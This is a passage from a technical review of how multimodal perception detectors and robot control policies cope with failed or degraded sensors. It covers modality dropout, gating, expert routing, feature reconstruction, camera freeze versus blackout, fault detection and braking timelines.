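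UniBEV's design can use either cameras or lidar alone, but it still needed modality dropout. The cameras, the weaker sensor, became useful by themselves only when training included camera-only examples. When Wang and colleagues left those examples out, the model scored 3.0 without lidar. When they left out the lidar-only examples instead, it scored 45.5 without cameras.

The channel weights are also limited because, like those in Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer, they stay fixed after training. They can adjust to a sensor that the system knows is absent, but a lidar covered in mud keeps the same weight as a clean one.

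### Gating by estimated reliability

A gate computes its weights anew for each input, as the walking robot's controller did with its terrain map. In Zhang and colleagues' Grace-BEV, a small network takes the average and the maximum of the lidar features over the whole map and computes a number α between 0 and 1. It uses α to mix the two image maps:

F_image = α F_guided + (1 − α) F_image-only

A second gate then scales each feature of this mixture and of the lidar map at each location, so it can reduce the influence of a damaged region.

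Adding Grace-BEV to the MIT version of BEVFusion raised the score without lidar from 0.0 to 32.8, and the score with full input from 66.9 to 68.3. α fell only from 0.81 with a working lidar to about 0.49 with none, although one would expect a measure of trust in the lidar to fall close to zero. Zhang and colleagues say that α is not a calibrated estimate of reliability.

Most of the improvement seems to come from having a camera path that works without lidar. Forcing the finished system to use only that path gave 31.6, so the learned mixture added 1.2 points. A camera-only detector trained by itself scored 32.6, almost the same as the full system without lidar.

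The order of training mattered too. Zhang and colleagues trained the camera path first, then the gates with the encoders frozen, and finally everything together. A version trained all together from the start scored only 4.8 without lidar. It also scored only 41.6 with full input, so it may not have trained for long enough.

A gate also has to detect a fault from the features it receives. A frozen lidar keeps producing ordinary averages and maxima, so α would probably stay high.

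### Separate experts for each set of sensors

MoME, a detector that Park and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, uses three decoders to avoid mixing a failed sensor's data into the result: one for the camera, one for the lidar and one for both. Each candidate object starts as a query, a list of numbers associated with a point in space. These queries don't come from lidar proposals. A router uses the camera and lidar features near each query's point to choose which decoder processes it.

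Park and colleagues first trained the decoders on complete data. They then froze the decoders and trained the router on examples of which a third lacked lidar, a third lacked cameras and a third had both. For each example, the correct choice was the decoder for the sensors that remained.

The table shows where the router sent the queries under different conditions:

| Condition | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
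|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No lidar | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar limited to a 120-degree arc | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Simulated fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Simulated snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |

MoME's router makes a separate choice for each object, so it handled the narrow lidar view well even though it had trained only on complete sensor losses. A version of MoME that considered the whole scene instead of the area around each query kept a smaller share of its normal score under faults than the single-decoder design MoME was based on.

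A simpler approach is to run all three decoders and keep the output with the highest confidence. When Park and colleagues tried this, the score with full input fell to 33.4. The decoders had been trained independently, so a confidence of 0.8 from one did not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

Fog and snow hardly changed the routing. That could be appropriate if both sensors were still useful, but the router had also never been trained on such weather. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) extended the idea in *SARFusion* by giving the router a summary of the whole scene as well as the local features. During training, they matched this summary to written descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. They report the best results among the detectors they compared in fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight. On clean data, SARFusion scored 71.1, about the same as the 71.2 that Park and colleagues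 report for MoME.

Separate experts also become impractical with many sensors, since five would need 31 decoders to cover every combination.

### Full input, no lidar and no cameras

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the image encoders and training methods differ. Zhang and colleagues published a single comparison that covers most of these designs and two detectors not yet described, CMT and MEFormer. CMT is trained with modality dropout and has a single decoder that draws on both sensors. MEFormer combines predictions made from different sets of sensors.

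| Detector | Full input | Lidar missing | Cameras missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) with modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |

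The newer designs no longer collapse without lidar, but they still lose about 30 points or more. Much of this loss is probably unavoidable with current cameras and image encoders, since estimating distance from images is hard. CMT reaches 37.8 with one decoder and modality dropout, so MoME's separate experts add only about 3 points.

Modality dropout alone lowered BEVFusion's score with full input by more than 10 points. This may partly reflect how long or how well that version was trained, because Wang and colleagues' retrained BEVFusion scored 22.6 without lidar instead of 12.1.

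The small differences near the top of the table are a weak basis for choosing a design. Park and colleagues report 71.2, 42.5 and 63.6 for MoME, up to 2.2 points higher than the figures in this table. The developers of Grace-BEV also produced the comparison.

Two other recent detectors achieve similar results in different ways. *LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a camera detector and uses lidar only to add geometric information. It scored 39.2 without lidar, though this design probably depends heavily on its cameras. *MambaFusion*, trained with a dropout rate of 0.15, kept 67.3 per cent of its normal score without lidar and 85.2 per cent without cameras.

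### Rebuilding the missing channel

Another approach is to estimate the missing sensor's features and pass them to the detector as if the sensor were still working. An estimate made only from the other sensor cannot add information about the scene. If X₁ is the surviving channel and h is the function that reconstructs the other one, then

I(Y; X₁, h(X₁)) = I(Y; X₁)

because anyone who has X₁ can compute h(X₁) too. In the linear example, a network can rebuild the lidar's copy of z₃ from the camera, but it can only guess the average for depth, so the unavoidable loss remains. Reconstruction can still help a great deal, because it gives the later layers the kind of input they expect and so lets them use the shared information.

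*M²-Occ* (2026) predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. When a camera is missing, it rebuilds that camera's features from the other views. Neighbouring views can show where a road or a wall probably continues, but not whether a child is standing where only the missing camera could see.

Past frames can help when a sensor is missing, because they contain information that only that sensor provided. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) uses stored features from the last six frames to predict the current ones. It then refines the prediction using the other sensor, giving less weight to regions where it estimates the prediction is unreliable. It works with an existing detector without retraining it.

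Li and colleagues dropped each sensor independently at random, so sometimes both were missing:

| Chance of losing each sensor per frame | CMT | CMT with ModalPatch | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.07 | 70.07 | 68.73 | 68.73 |
| 10% | 60.51 | 67.96 | 60.74 | 63.37 |
| 30% | 42.90 | 58.77 | 43.26 | 50.59 |
| 50% | 27.21 | 44.21 | 27.74 | 31.43 |

When each sensor is missing at a rate of 50 per cent, both are missing in a quarter of the frames. A design with a separate decoder for each combination of sensors would have no input in those frames, but ModalPatch can still use its memory.

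ModalPatch's memory gets worse as a gap continues. While a sensor is missing, ModalPatch stores its own predictions and uses them to make the next ones, so errors can build up. Even at the 50 per cent rate, the chance that a sensor is missing for five given frames in a row is only 1 in 32, so these results mostly concern short gaps. If a lidar stopped working for the rest of a journey, the memory would soon be out of date, because the car would have left the street where the lidar last worked.

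### Computing costs and misplaced trust

The extra computation can be small. Park and colleagues measured 274 milliseconds per frame for MoME, compared with 270 for the single-decoder design and 310 for running all three decoders. MoME saves time because each query passes through only one decoder. Zhang and colleagues report that Grace-BEV adds 1.2 million parameters to a detector with 40.8 million and raises the time per frame from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds. That increase is surprisingly small for a system that computes two image maps, and it was measured on only one type of graphics processor.

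Training takes more work, since both systems need several stages. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues describe an alternative in which a later step combines the outputs of two separate detectors. This design keeps working if either sensor is lost, but engineers must maintain several components and can't easily train them together.

Fusing data from a misleading sensor can be worse than not having that sensor. In Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, the lidar-only detector CenterPoint scored 56.3 in clear conditions, about 10 points below the fusion detectors. At the second-highest level of simulated snow, it scored 11.9, while TransFusion scored 6.4, BEVFusion 7.0 and CMT 7.5. A camera-only detector scored 0.0, so the images were probably of little use and may have interfered with the fusion detectors' use of the lidar data. But the detectors also process lidar data differently, and some may cope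 better with the false points that snow creates.

Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion's score in that snow to 12.1, about level with lidar alone. At the worst level of simulated darkness, BEVFusion without Grace-BEV scored 62.1, well above the lidar-only CenterPoint's 56.3, even though the camera-only detector fell to 2.0. Darkness left the lidar data intact, whereas the snow corrupted data from both sensors.

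## Robots that must act while a sensor is failing

A robot's output is a movement, so a mistake changes what its sensors record next. If a bad image sends an arm two centimetres too far to the left, the next movement starts from there, and the next image shows the scene from a position that may never have occurred in training. By contrast, when a detector is tested on recorded drives, missing a cyclist in one frame doesn't change the next frame, because the detector's output doesn't move the camera. In a closed loop like the robot's, the harm depends on how long a fault lasts as well as how severe it is.

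In an example with invented numbers, a gripper starts 10 centimetres from a cup and at each step moves a fifth of the distance its sensor reports.

| Sensor | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 5.1 cm short | 1.1 cm short | At the cup |
| Random error, standard deviation 3 cm | 5.1 cm short, give or take 0.9 | 1.1 cm short, give or take 1 | At the cup, give or take 1 cm |
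| Always reads 3 cm too far | 3.7 cm short | 1.6 cm past | 3 cm past |
| Blackout that reads as zero | 10 cm short | 10 cm short | 10 cm short |
| Frozen at 10 cm | 4 cm short | 10 cm past | Further past with every step |

Random errors do little harm here because each new reading includes the effect of earlier mistakes, so the gripper can correct them. A frozen sensor no longer registers those effects. If the freeze lasts three steps, the gripper is about a centimetre off course and recovers. If it lasts ten, the gripper drives through the cup.

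*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) tested navigation policies with lidar readings that were noisy in one region of the map. A policy trained without noise reached its goal in 83.0 per cent of runs when there was no noisy region and in 35.2 per cent when the region was at its largest, presumably in part because the robot spent longer inside it. Training with a smaller noisy region raised the success rate with the largest region to 54.0 per cent, but lowered the rate with no noisy region to 68.0 per cent. Short gaps in sensor input can be much less harmful. *Learning to Fly* (2026) tested drones that steer by a visual target, and found that intermittent loss of the visual input had little effect on any controller, while visual noise cut the reward of the learned policies by about a quarter.

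### Blackout and freeze in two robot policies

Suh and colleagues, whose work was discussed earlier, provide the most detailed evidence on camera faults. They used two models, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. Each model receives images from a scene camera, which views the table from outside, and a wrist camera on the arm. They trained one version of each model with proprioception (here the position and orientation of the hand and the positions of the fingers) and one without.

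The main tests took place in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects on a tabletop. Each fault lasted a whole episode. The table shows the percentage of 450 episodes in which each policy completed its task.

| Camera fault | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with proprioception | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Scene blackout | 28.9 | 9.1 | 51.6 | 34.4 |
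| Scene freeze | 5.8 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Wrist blackout | 13.1 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrist freeze | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing was worse than blackout in every comparison but one, where both scores were zero. Under a freeze, the policy keeps receiving a picture of the arm in its starting position, so it can keep making movements that suited that position, like the gripper in the example. Under blackout, the policies also made smaller movements than normal.

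The two faults differ more than the success rates suggest. The next table covers one group of 150 episodes in which π0.5 used proprioception and the wrist camera was faulty from the start.

| Outcome | Normal | Blackout | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, % of episodes | 95.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Touching something other than the target or table, % of steps | 2.0 | 1.4 | 19.5 |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm, % of episodes | 2.0 | 5.3 | 42.7 |
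| Contact force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second, % of episodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit, % of episodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

With GR00T, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 82.0 per cent of episodes under the freeze and 3.3 per cent under blackout. Blackout mostly leaves the robot ineffective, while the freeze often makes it push hard against things. Success rates alone would not show this difference, because both faults usually make the robot fail.

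Blackout was worse than a freeze in one respect, which was how often the versions without proprioception dropped the object. When the wrist camera blacked out after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped it in 28.7 per cent of episodes and GR00T in 42.7 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for both under a freeze. Blackout made the policies switch back and forth between opening and closing the gripper. An image frozen just after the grasp still shows closed fingers, which probably kept the command at "close". With proprioception, drops under blackout fell to 4.0 and 6.7 per cent, and the difference between the two faults was small enough to be due to chance.

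### The dominant camera changes during a task

When the wrist camera froze at the start, π0.5 never succeeded in those 150 episodes, but when it froze after the gripper had closed, the success rate was 69.3 per cent. When the scene camera froze, the success rate rose only from 2.7 per cent with a freeze at the start to 6.7 per cent with a freeze after the gripper had closed. Once the gripper holds an object, the wrist camera's view may change little in the ways that matter, so an old image stays roughly right. The policy still has to find where to put the object down, and a stale scene image is misleading for that task.

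Suh and colleagues tested this more directly by shifting the target object three centimetres in only one camera's image. They measured how far this moved the policy's command towards the one it gave when both images showed the shift. When π0.5's hand was within 6 centimetres of the target, shifting the wrist image alone produced 87 per cent of the full change, and shifting the scene image alone produced 3 per cent. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the figures were 61 and 38 per cent. An ablation test averaged over whole episodes would not reveal this change with distance.

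Suh and colleagues also hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera. π0.5 then completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks with proprioception and 18.7 per cent without it. Proprioception gives the arm's position from the joint sensors, so that information remains available when the camera can't see the arm. But it contains nothing about the objects, and when the researchers hid those from the wrist camera, success fell to 2.7 per cent with or without proprioception.

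Some of the tests were repeated on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal trials, nine with the scene camera black, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successful blackout trials, the arm also touched something it should not have. Without proprioception, π0.5 never succeeded when the scene camera was black or frozen. The real trials support the simulated results on which camera matters more. In simulation, the joints also came closer to their limits when a camera froze, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

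### Training with black images

Suh and colleagues avoided much of this loss by retraining π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in some of the examples, a form of modality dropout. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of the versions with proprioception in simulation.

| Images blacked out in training | Normal | Scene blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist blackout | Wrist freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
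| None | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera, 20% of examples | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera, 20% of examples | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either camera, 10% each | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

A policy trained with wrist-camera blackouts reached 73.3 per cent without that camera, so losing it need not lower performance by more than about 20 points. GR00T reached 93.3 per cent in the same test. The scene camera shows the objects well enough for most of these tasks, but ordinary training had not taught the policies to use it for grasping.

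Training on a single camera's blackouts seems to have made π0.5 more dependent on the other camera, as the linear example predicts. Its score under a wrist-camera blackout fell by about 6 points after training on scene-camera blackouts, and its score under a scene-camera blackout fell by about 5 after training on wrist-camera blackouts. These drops are small, and most of the settings had only one or two training runs. The same bias could explain why such training helped against a freeze, since a policy trained to work without the scene camera relies less on it, even when its image is old rather than black. When either camera could go black during training, the policy had to keep using both, and its scores under a freeze were much lower.

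A robot has the same working sensors whether a camera freezes or goes black. A policy that could detect a stale image could ignore it and do as well as in a blackout. For the wrist-trained π0.5, the gap between 73.3 per cent in a blackout and 30.0 per cent in a freeze is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by failing to detect the stale image. In this group of tasks, the same training did not improve GR00T's performance under a wrist freeze.

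Higher success rates did not always mean safer movement. In the version of π0.5 without proprioception, training on wrist-camera blackouts reduced excessive joint speeds when the wrist image froze, but raised the share of steps with unwanted contact from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. With the scene camera black, replacing the faulty image's features with their average over normal training images raised success from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but also raised the share of episodes in which the arm displaced another object from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. The same replacement lowered success when a wrist-camera fault began around the time of the grasp.

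### Noise in the arm's reported position

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Luma AI, tests faults in the whole robot set-up, again only in simulation. It keeps LIBERO's tasks but introduces eleven kinds of change, such as moving the cameras, changing the controller's timing, and raising or lowering the table, each at five levels of severity. It tests nine vision-language-action models. Average success across the eight models tested on every group of tasks fell from 0.932 without changes to 0.767 at the middle severity level and 0.509 at the highest.

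Moving the scene camera lowered success the most, to 0.448 at the middle level. Adding noise to the hand position and orientation reported to the policy had the least effect, leaving success at 0.931. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the models locate the arm by sight. As further evidence, they report that one model, OpenVLA-OFT, kept its normal success of 0.970 on one group of tasks even when they completely corrupted the reported position.

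The average is hard to interpret because it includes models that could not have failed this test. According to Suh and colleagues, neither MolmoAct nor the released LIBERO version of π0.5 takes the arm's state as an input, so noise in that state cannot affect them. X-VLA did lose some performance, falling from 0.976 to an average of 0.927 over the five noise levels. The experiment on OpenVLA-OFT is stronger evidence of reliance on vision, but it covers only one model.

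A robot still needs its joint sensors even if its policy ignores proprioception. In the main test, the motor controller still received the true joint positions and carried out each command correctly. When Cui and colleagues added the noise to the controller's readings instead, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 0.960 to 0.470 at an error of 2 centimetres.

Cui and colleagues also compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a model of the same design with further training on visual disturbances. OFT-Plus did much better when the scene camera was tilted (0.867 against 0.701) or moved (0.787 against 0.590). They say it improved only on the camera faults covered by its training, although their results also show a smaller gain when the field of view changed (0.922 against 0.874). A twisted wrist camera and a calibration error that turned every command in the wrong direction without changing the images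 were as harmful to OFT-Plus as to OpenVLA-OFT.

### When proprioception dominates

Other researchers have found policies with the opposite dependence. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a pen in a holder on a real robot. All the demonstrations used a table 80 centimetres high. The table below shows successes in 30 trials at that height and two others.

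| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With proprioception, readings shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With proprioception, noise of up to 5 cm in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without proprioception | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without proprioception, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

All the sensors worked in these trials. The policy had apparently learned which movement followed each arm position in the demonstrations, and it followed this pattern even though the cameras clearly showed the pen. The position readings are a few precise numbers that predict the next movement almost perfectly as long as the table does not move, so a network can learn from them quickly. This fits the hypothesis that networks come to rely on the channel they learn from fastest.

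Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that the problem occurs mainly when the robot changes from one motion to another. The robot has to locate its next target during these transitions, but vision played only a limited part in them. Their method, GAP, estimates the probability that each moment is a transition and reduces the training updates from proprioception there. *ReViP* (2026) attributes "false completion" to the same dominance of proprioception over vision, and strengthens the visual input with cues about task progress. It reports that removing proprioception doesn't eliminate the bias and can worsen performance.

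These findings are compatible with LIBERO-RIG because the tests and the training data differ. Noise makes the reported position inaccurate, but a new table height leaves it accurate and changes which movement is right for that position. A policy could therefore tolerate noise and still fail at a new height. Training data probably matter even more. Cui and colleagues also changed the table height, by up to 10 centimetres, and their π0 still scored 0.864 on average, compared with 0.919 on all its normal tasks. LIBERO has forty tasks, while Zhao and colleagues' robot had learned one task at one height, so that robot's arm position was a much better guide to the right movement. The same kind of policy can depend on different channels after different training.

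Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out proprioception if the cameras can see everything relevant and the policy outputs movements relative to the hand's current position. Across their real tasks, this raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent after sideways shifts. But it removes the backup that Suh and colleagues found useful when a camera went black. A less drastic option would be to keep the proprioceptive readings and train the policy to rely on them less. Shikada and colleagues did this with targeted dropout, and FACTR reduced reliance on vision instead.

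### Walking with failed joint sensors

For a walking robot, stopping may not be a safe response to a fault. Cassie, a two-legged robot, topples if it loses power in mid-squat. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Conference on Robot Learning, 2024), Peri, Pandit and colleagues trained a neural network to keep Cassie walking when sensors fail. They trained it by trial and error in simulation, randomly removing readings from sensors in the shins and ankles (the tarsus joints). The network also received a list of ones and zeros marking which sensors were working, so it could distinguish a missing reading from a joint angle of zero.

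In tests on the real robot, Cassie fell under a standard policy when either shin sensor failed, and it walked and turned more slowly when an ankle sensor failed. The masked policy kept Cassie walking even with all four sensors off, but faster than commanded. It covered the test distance of 2.43 metres in 7.65 seconds, instead of the roughly 9.7 seconds expected at the commanded speed. Each result is an average of only two trials.

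One alternative is to predict the missing reading from recent ones. In simulation this worked better than filling in zeros but worse than masked training. Peri and colleagues suspect that the errors compound, because a wrong estimate causes a wrong movement, which takes the robot into states where the estimates are even worse. In simulated tasks with robot arms and several cameras, their method kept roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its normal performance with only one camera left. The same network without the random removal did poorly on the pick-and-place tasks.

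Peri and colleagues never removed sensors that the motor controller needed, and they assumed that the failed sensor had already been identified. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) also notes that their method has no way to choose which sensors to mask.

Some learned policies depend on sensor readings they do not need. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), the performance of a standard learned policy deteriorated rapidly when a single uninformative sensor was disturbed. A policy trained with random values in that sensor learned to disregard it and avoided the loss entirely. Simple oscillators that move the joints in a fixed rhythm were unaffected because they use no sensors, but they cannot react to a push.

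### Memory of past readings

A robot can also use memory to fill gaps in its sensor readings. If it knew a joint's angle and speed a tenth of a second ago, it can estimate the angle now. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of policy on four simulated robots. The policies were all trained with PPO, a common trial-and-error algorithm. Sensors failed at random, both individually and in groups (as they would if they shared a power line), and each worked only about 60 per cent of the time.

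A simple network without memory often did best when every sensor worked. When sensors failed, a transformer with access to a stored list of recent readings had the highest median score on all four robots, and recurrent networks were much less robust. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that gaps in the readings disrupt a recurrent network's running memory, whereas a transformer can select only the useful past readings.

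The outages were very short, however. A failed group had a 90 per cent chance of recovering at each step, so an average outage lasted about 1.1 steps and only one in a thousand lasted more than three. The results therefore show that memory can compensate for brief sensor outages, but they provide little evidence about a sensor that does not recover. The policies also received a marker for each missing reading, so they did not have to detect the failures.

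Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much failures can reduce reward. On average, each sensor adds to this limit in proportion to the share of time it is down and the typical size of its readings. The total scales with how sharply the policy's actions change when its readings change, how much those actions affect later reward, and the policy's time horizon. Whether sensors fail together or separately does not affect the average. Longer outages make the result less predictable, so the limit that holds with high probability is looser.

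The proof implies that a policy whose actions change smoothly with its readings stands to lose less performance when a sensor fails. But it uses a single sensitivity value for all sensors, so it can't distinguish a policy that depends on one sensor from one that depends on all of them. It also assumes that failures are unrelated to what the robot is doing, which would not hold if hard landings shook a connector loose. The proof covers only policies that act on their current readings alone, so it does not explain why the transformer did better.

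A robot with a permanent sensor fault may have to keep learning. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes simulated robots that continue to train after a fault. The best versions came close to their original performance when a sensor's readings shifted, but recovery was only partial after a sensor failed completely.

### Driving off road by day and night

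MAMMOTH is a driving policy for a real ground robot with a colour camera, a thermal camera, a lidar and a speed reading. Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026), in *MAMMOTH*, trained it with modality dropout at a rate of 0.5 for every channel except the thermal camera, which had a rate of 0.2 because part of the training data contained no thermal images. They then switched off sensors while the robot explored rough, wooded ground at about 0.8 metres a second. The table shows collisions per minute.

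| Working channels | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All but the colour camera | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| All but the thermal camera | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All but the lidar | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| All but speed | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Colour and thermal cameras | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Colour camera and lidar | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Colour camera alone | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Losing one channel never caused performance to collapse as it did in the camera-fault tests. Losing the colour camera made no difference at night, when it captures little anyway. With only the colour camera left, collisions roughly doubled. NoMaD, an existing policy that uses only a colour camera, had 1.3 collisions a minute by day, or 2.1 after further training on the same off-road data. Much of MAMMOTH's decline in performance with only the colour camera was therefore probably unavoidable.

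Each test with missing sensors lasted 12 minutes by day and 12 by night, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The night-time rates of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, correspond to about 6 and 10 collisions. Kotian and colleagues credit modality dropout for the robot's tolerance of missing sensors, but they publish no results for a version trained without it. Some of that tolerance may come from the network's design, which sends each channel's data to a changing selection of small expert networks.

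## Noticing that a sensor has degraded, and systems that have only one

Most of the training methods described so far shift weight from one kind of sensor to another, so they need a second kind that carries some of the same information, which a car with only cameras doesn't have.

Suppose the car in the linear example has a camera and no lidar. The best weights on colour and z₃ are 1 and 3, and the expected squared error is 4, because nothing in the car measures depth. If the camera goes black, the prediction is zero whatever the weights are, so the error rises to 14, the same as from guessing, and the whole increase is unavoidable loss. Modality dropout would not help, because training examples with the camera blacked out have the same expected loss of 14 for every choice of weights, so the best weights don't change.

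Training can still help with partial damage. If mud covers one corner of a camera's view, the image shows the rest of the road, and a neighbouring camera may cover part of the gap. But fog or low sun can degrade several cameras at once. When too little information is left, safety depends on noticing the loss and doing something that is safe without the sensor, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person.

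### How a system can notice a fault

The simplest checks test the signal without interpreting the scene. Software can verify that each frame arrives on time, that its timestamp has advanced and that its values are within the normal range. This catches a cut cable or a crashed driver program. Comparing consecutive frames can also catch many freezes, because random pixel noise makes two fresh frames almost never identical, even in a parked car. A camera facing the sun passes all these checks because it is working as designed.

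Image-quality checks estimate how usable the picture is. Blur and fog reduce the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and glare increases the number of pixels at maximum brightness, so a program can measure either quantity. Engineers can also train a classifier on images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. Each method produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system raises an alarm.

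That choice is hard because bad visibility is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it affects one minute of driving in 1,000, and that a monitor detects 99 per cent of the bad minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes, it catches 99 of the 100 bad ones and raises 999 false alarms. Only one alarm in eleven is real, so drivers may learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 80 of the bad minutes. Nearly half of the alarms would then be real, but the car would give no warning in 20 bad minutes instead of one.

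The driving network's own uncertainty is another clue. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and engineers can train several networks and measure how far their outputs differ. But a network can give high confidence scores on inputs unlike any in its training, and scores from different networks may not be comparable, as Park and colleagues found. A more basic problem is that a detector scores only the objects it finds. If it misses a parked lorry in fog, it produces no low score that could serve as a warning.

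A system with two sensors can compare their readings. Suppose a camera puts an object 52 metres away, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a lidar puts it at 44, with a typical error of 0.1. The difference of 8 metres is four times its usual size, so something is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is at fault, or whether a knock has spoiled the calibration between them. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one. Two sensors can also agree when both are wrong, because thick fog can hide the same lorry from the camera and the lidar.

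Finally, a system can check its readings for consistency over time. If the software has tracked a car 40 metres ahead for five seconds and the car vanishes between one frame and the next, the camera has probably lost sight of it. A camera-only car can also compare its images with its wheel speed. If the wheels are turning but the picture isn't changing, the picture is out of date, the kind of fault that misled the robots in Suh and colleagues' tests. Slow changes are harder to catch. When condensation spreads across a lens over ten minutes, each frame looks almost the same as the one before, so the software has to compare the current frame with a much older one, taken when the lens was clean.

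### What one sensor's data can reveal about its own faults

The linear example also shows why a second sensor makes faults much easier to detect. Normal camera readings of z₃ have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose z₃ follows a bell curve and a fault adds noise with variance 1. If the camera reads 1, the probability density is 0.24 for a working camera and 0.22 for a faulty one, so the reading is almost no evidence either way. If a lidar reads 0.2 at the same time, and both sensors normally have errors of about 0.1, the difference of 0.8 is more than five times what two working sensors would typically produce.

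There is a general limit behind this. Let P be the distribution of the data from a working sensor and Q the distribution from a faulty one. If both conditions are equally common, the lowest error rate that any monitor can reach is

½(1 − D(P, Q))

where D, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A black image on a sunny day almost never comes from a working camera, so D is close to 1 and a monitor can be nearly perfect. A single frozen frame is a genuine image from a working camera, so D is close to 0 and a monitor that examines one frame at a time can do no better than toss a coin. A better classifier can get closer to the limit, but only more data, from earlier frames or another sensor, can change it.

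A system with one camera can detect many problems in its images, including most thick fog, but not what the fog is hiding, because an empty road and a road with a lorry just out of sight produce the same picture. A safe system has to treat the hidden part as unknown instead of empty, which learned controllers don't necessarily do. Miki and colleagues' walking robot, for example, acts as if the ground continues beyond a cliff edge.

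### The seconds between an alert and an impact

A car at 108 km/h (67 mph) covers 30 metres every second. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks its lane and the system, whose sensor has degraded, alerts the driver. The table shows what happens if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, as an attentive driver might, or 3 seconds, as someone who has looked away might, and then brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared. These figures are all illustrative assumptions. The first column gives the time to impact if the car keeps its speed.

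| Time from alert to impact | Distance left | Result with 1.5 s reaction | Result with 3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | Hits at 108 km/h | Hits at 108 km/h |
| 2 s | 60 m | Hits at 95 km/h | Hits at 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | Hits at 59 km/h | Hits at 108 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | Stops 11 m short | Hits at 79 km/h |
| 6 s | 180 m | Stops 71 m short | Stops 26 m short |

The attentive driver needs 109 metres to stop, or about 3.6 seconds of warning, and the distracted one needs 154 metres, or 5.1 seconds. If the alert comes one second before impact, neither driver has time to start braking.

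If the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, from the moment of the alert until the driver takes over, the two distances fall to 88 and 108 metres. Both are still too long in fog that hides everything beyond 80 metres if the system waits for an obstacle to appear. The system has to detect the fog and slow the car to about 88 km/h before an obstacle appears, because that is the highest speed at which the attentive driver could stop within 80 metres.

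### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down is the easiest fallback to justify. It requires only that the system detect the loss, and it gives the system more time for everything else it has to do. A false alarm usually causes only a short delay, though slowing suddenly on a fast road can also be dangerous.

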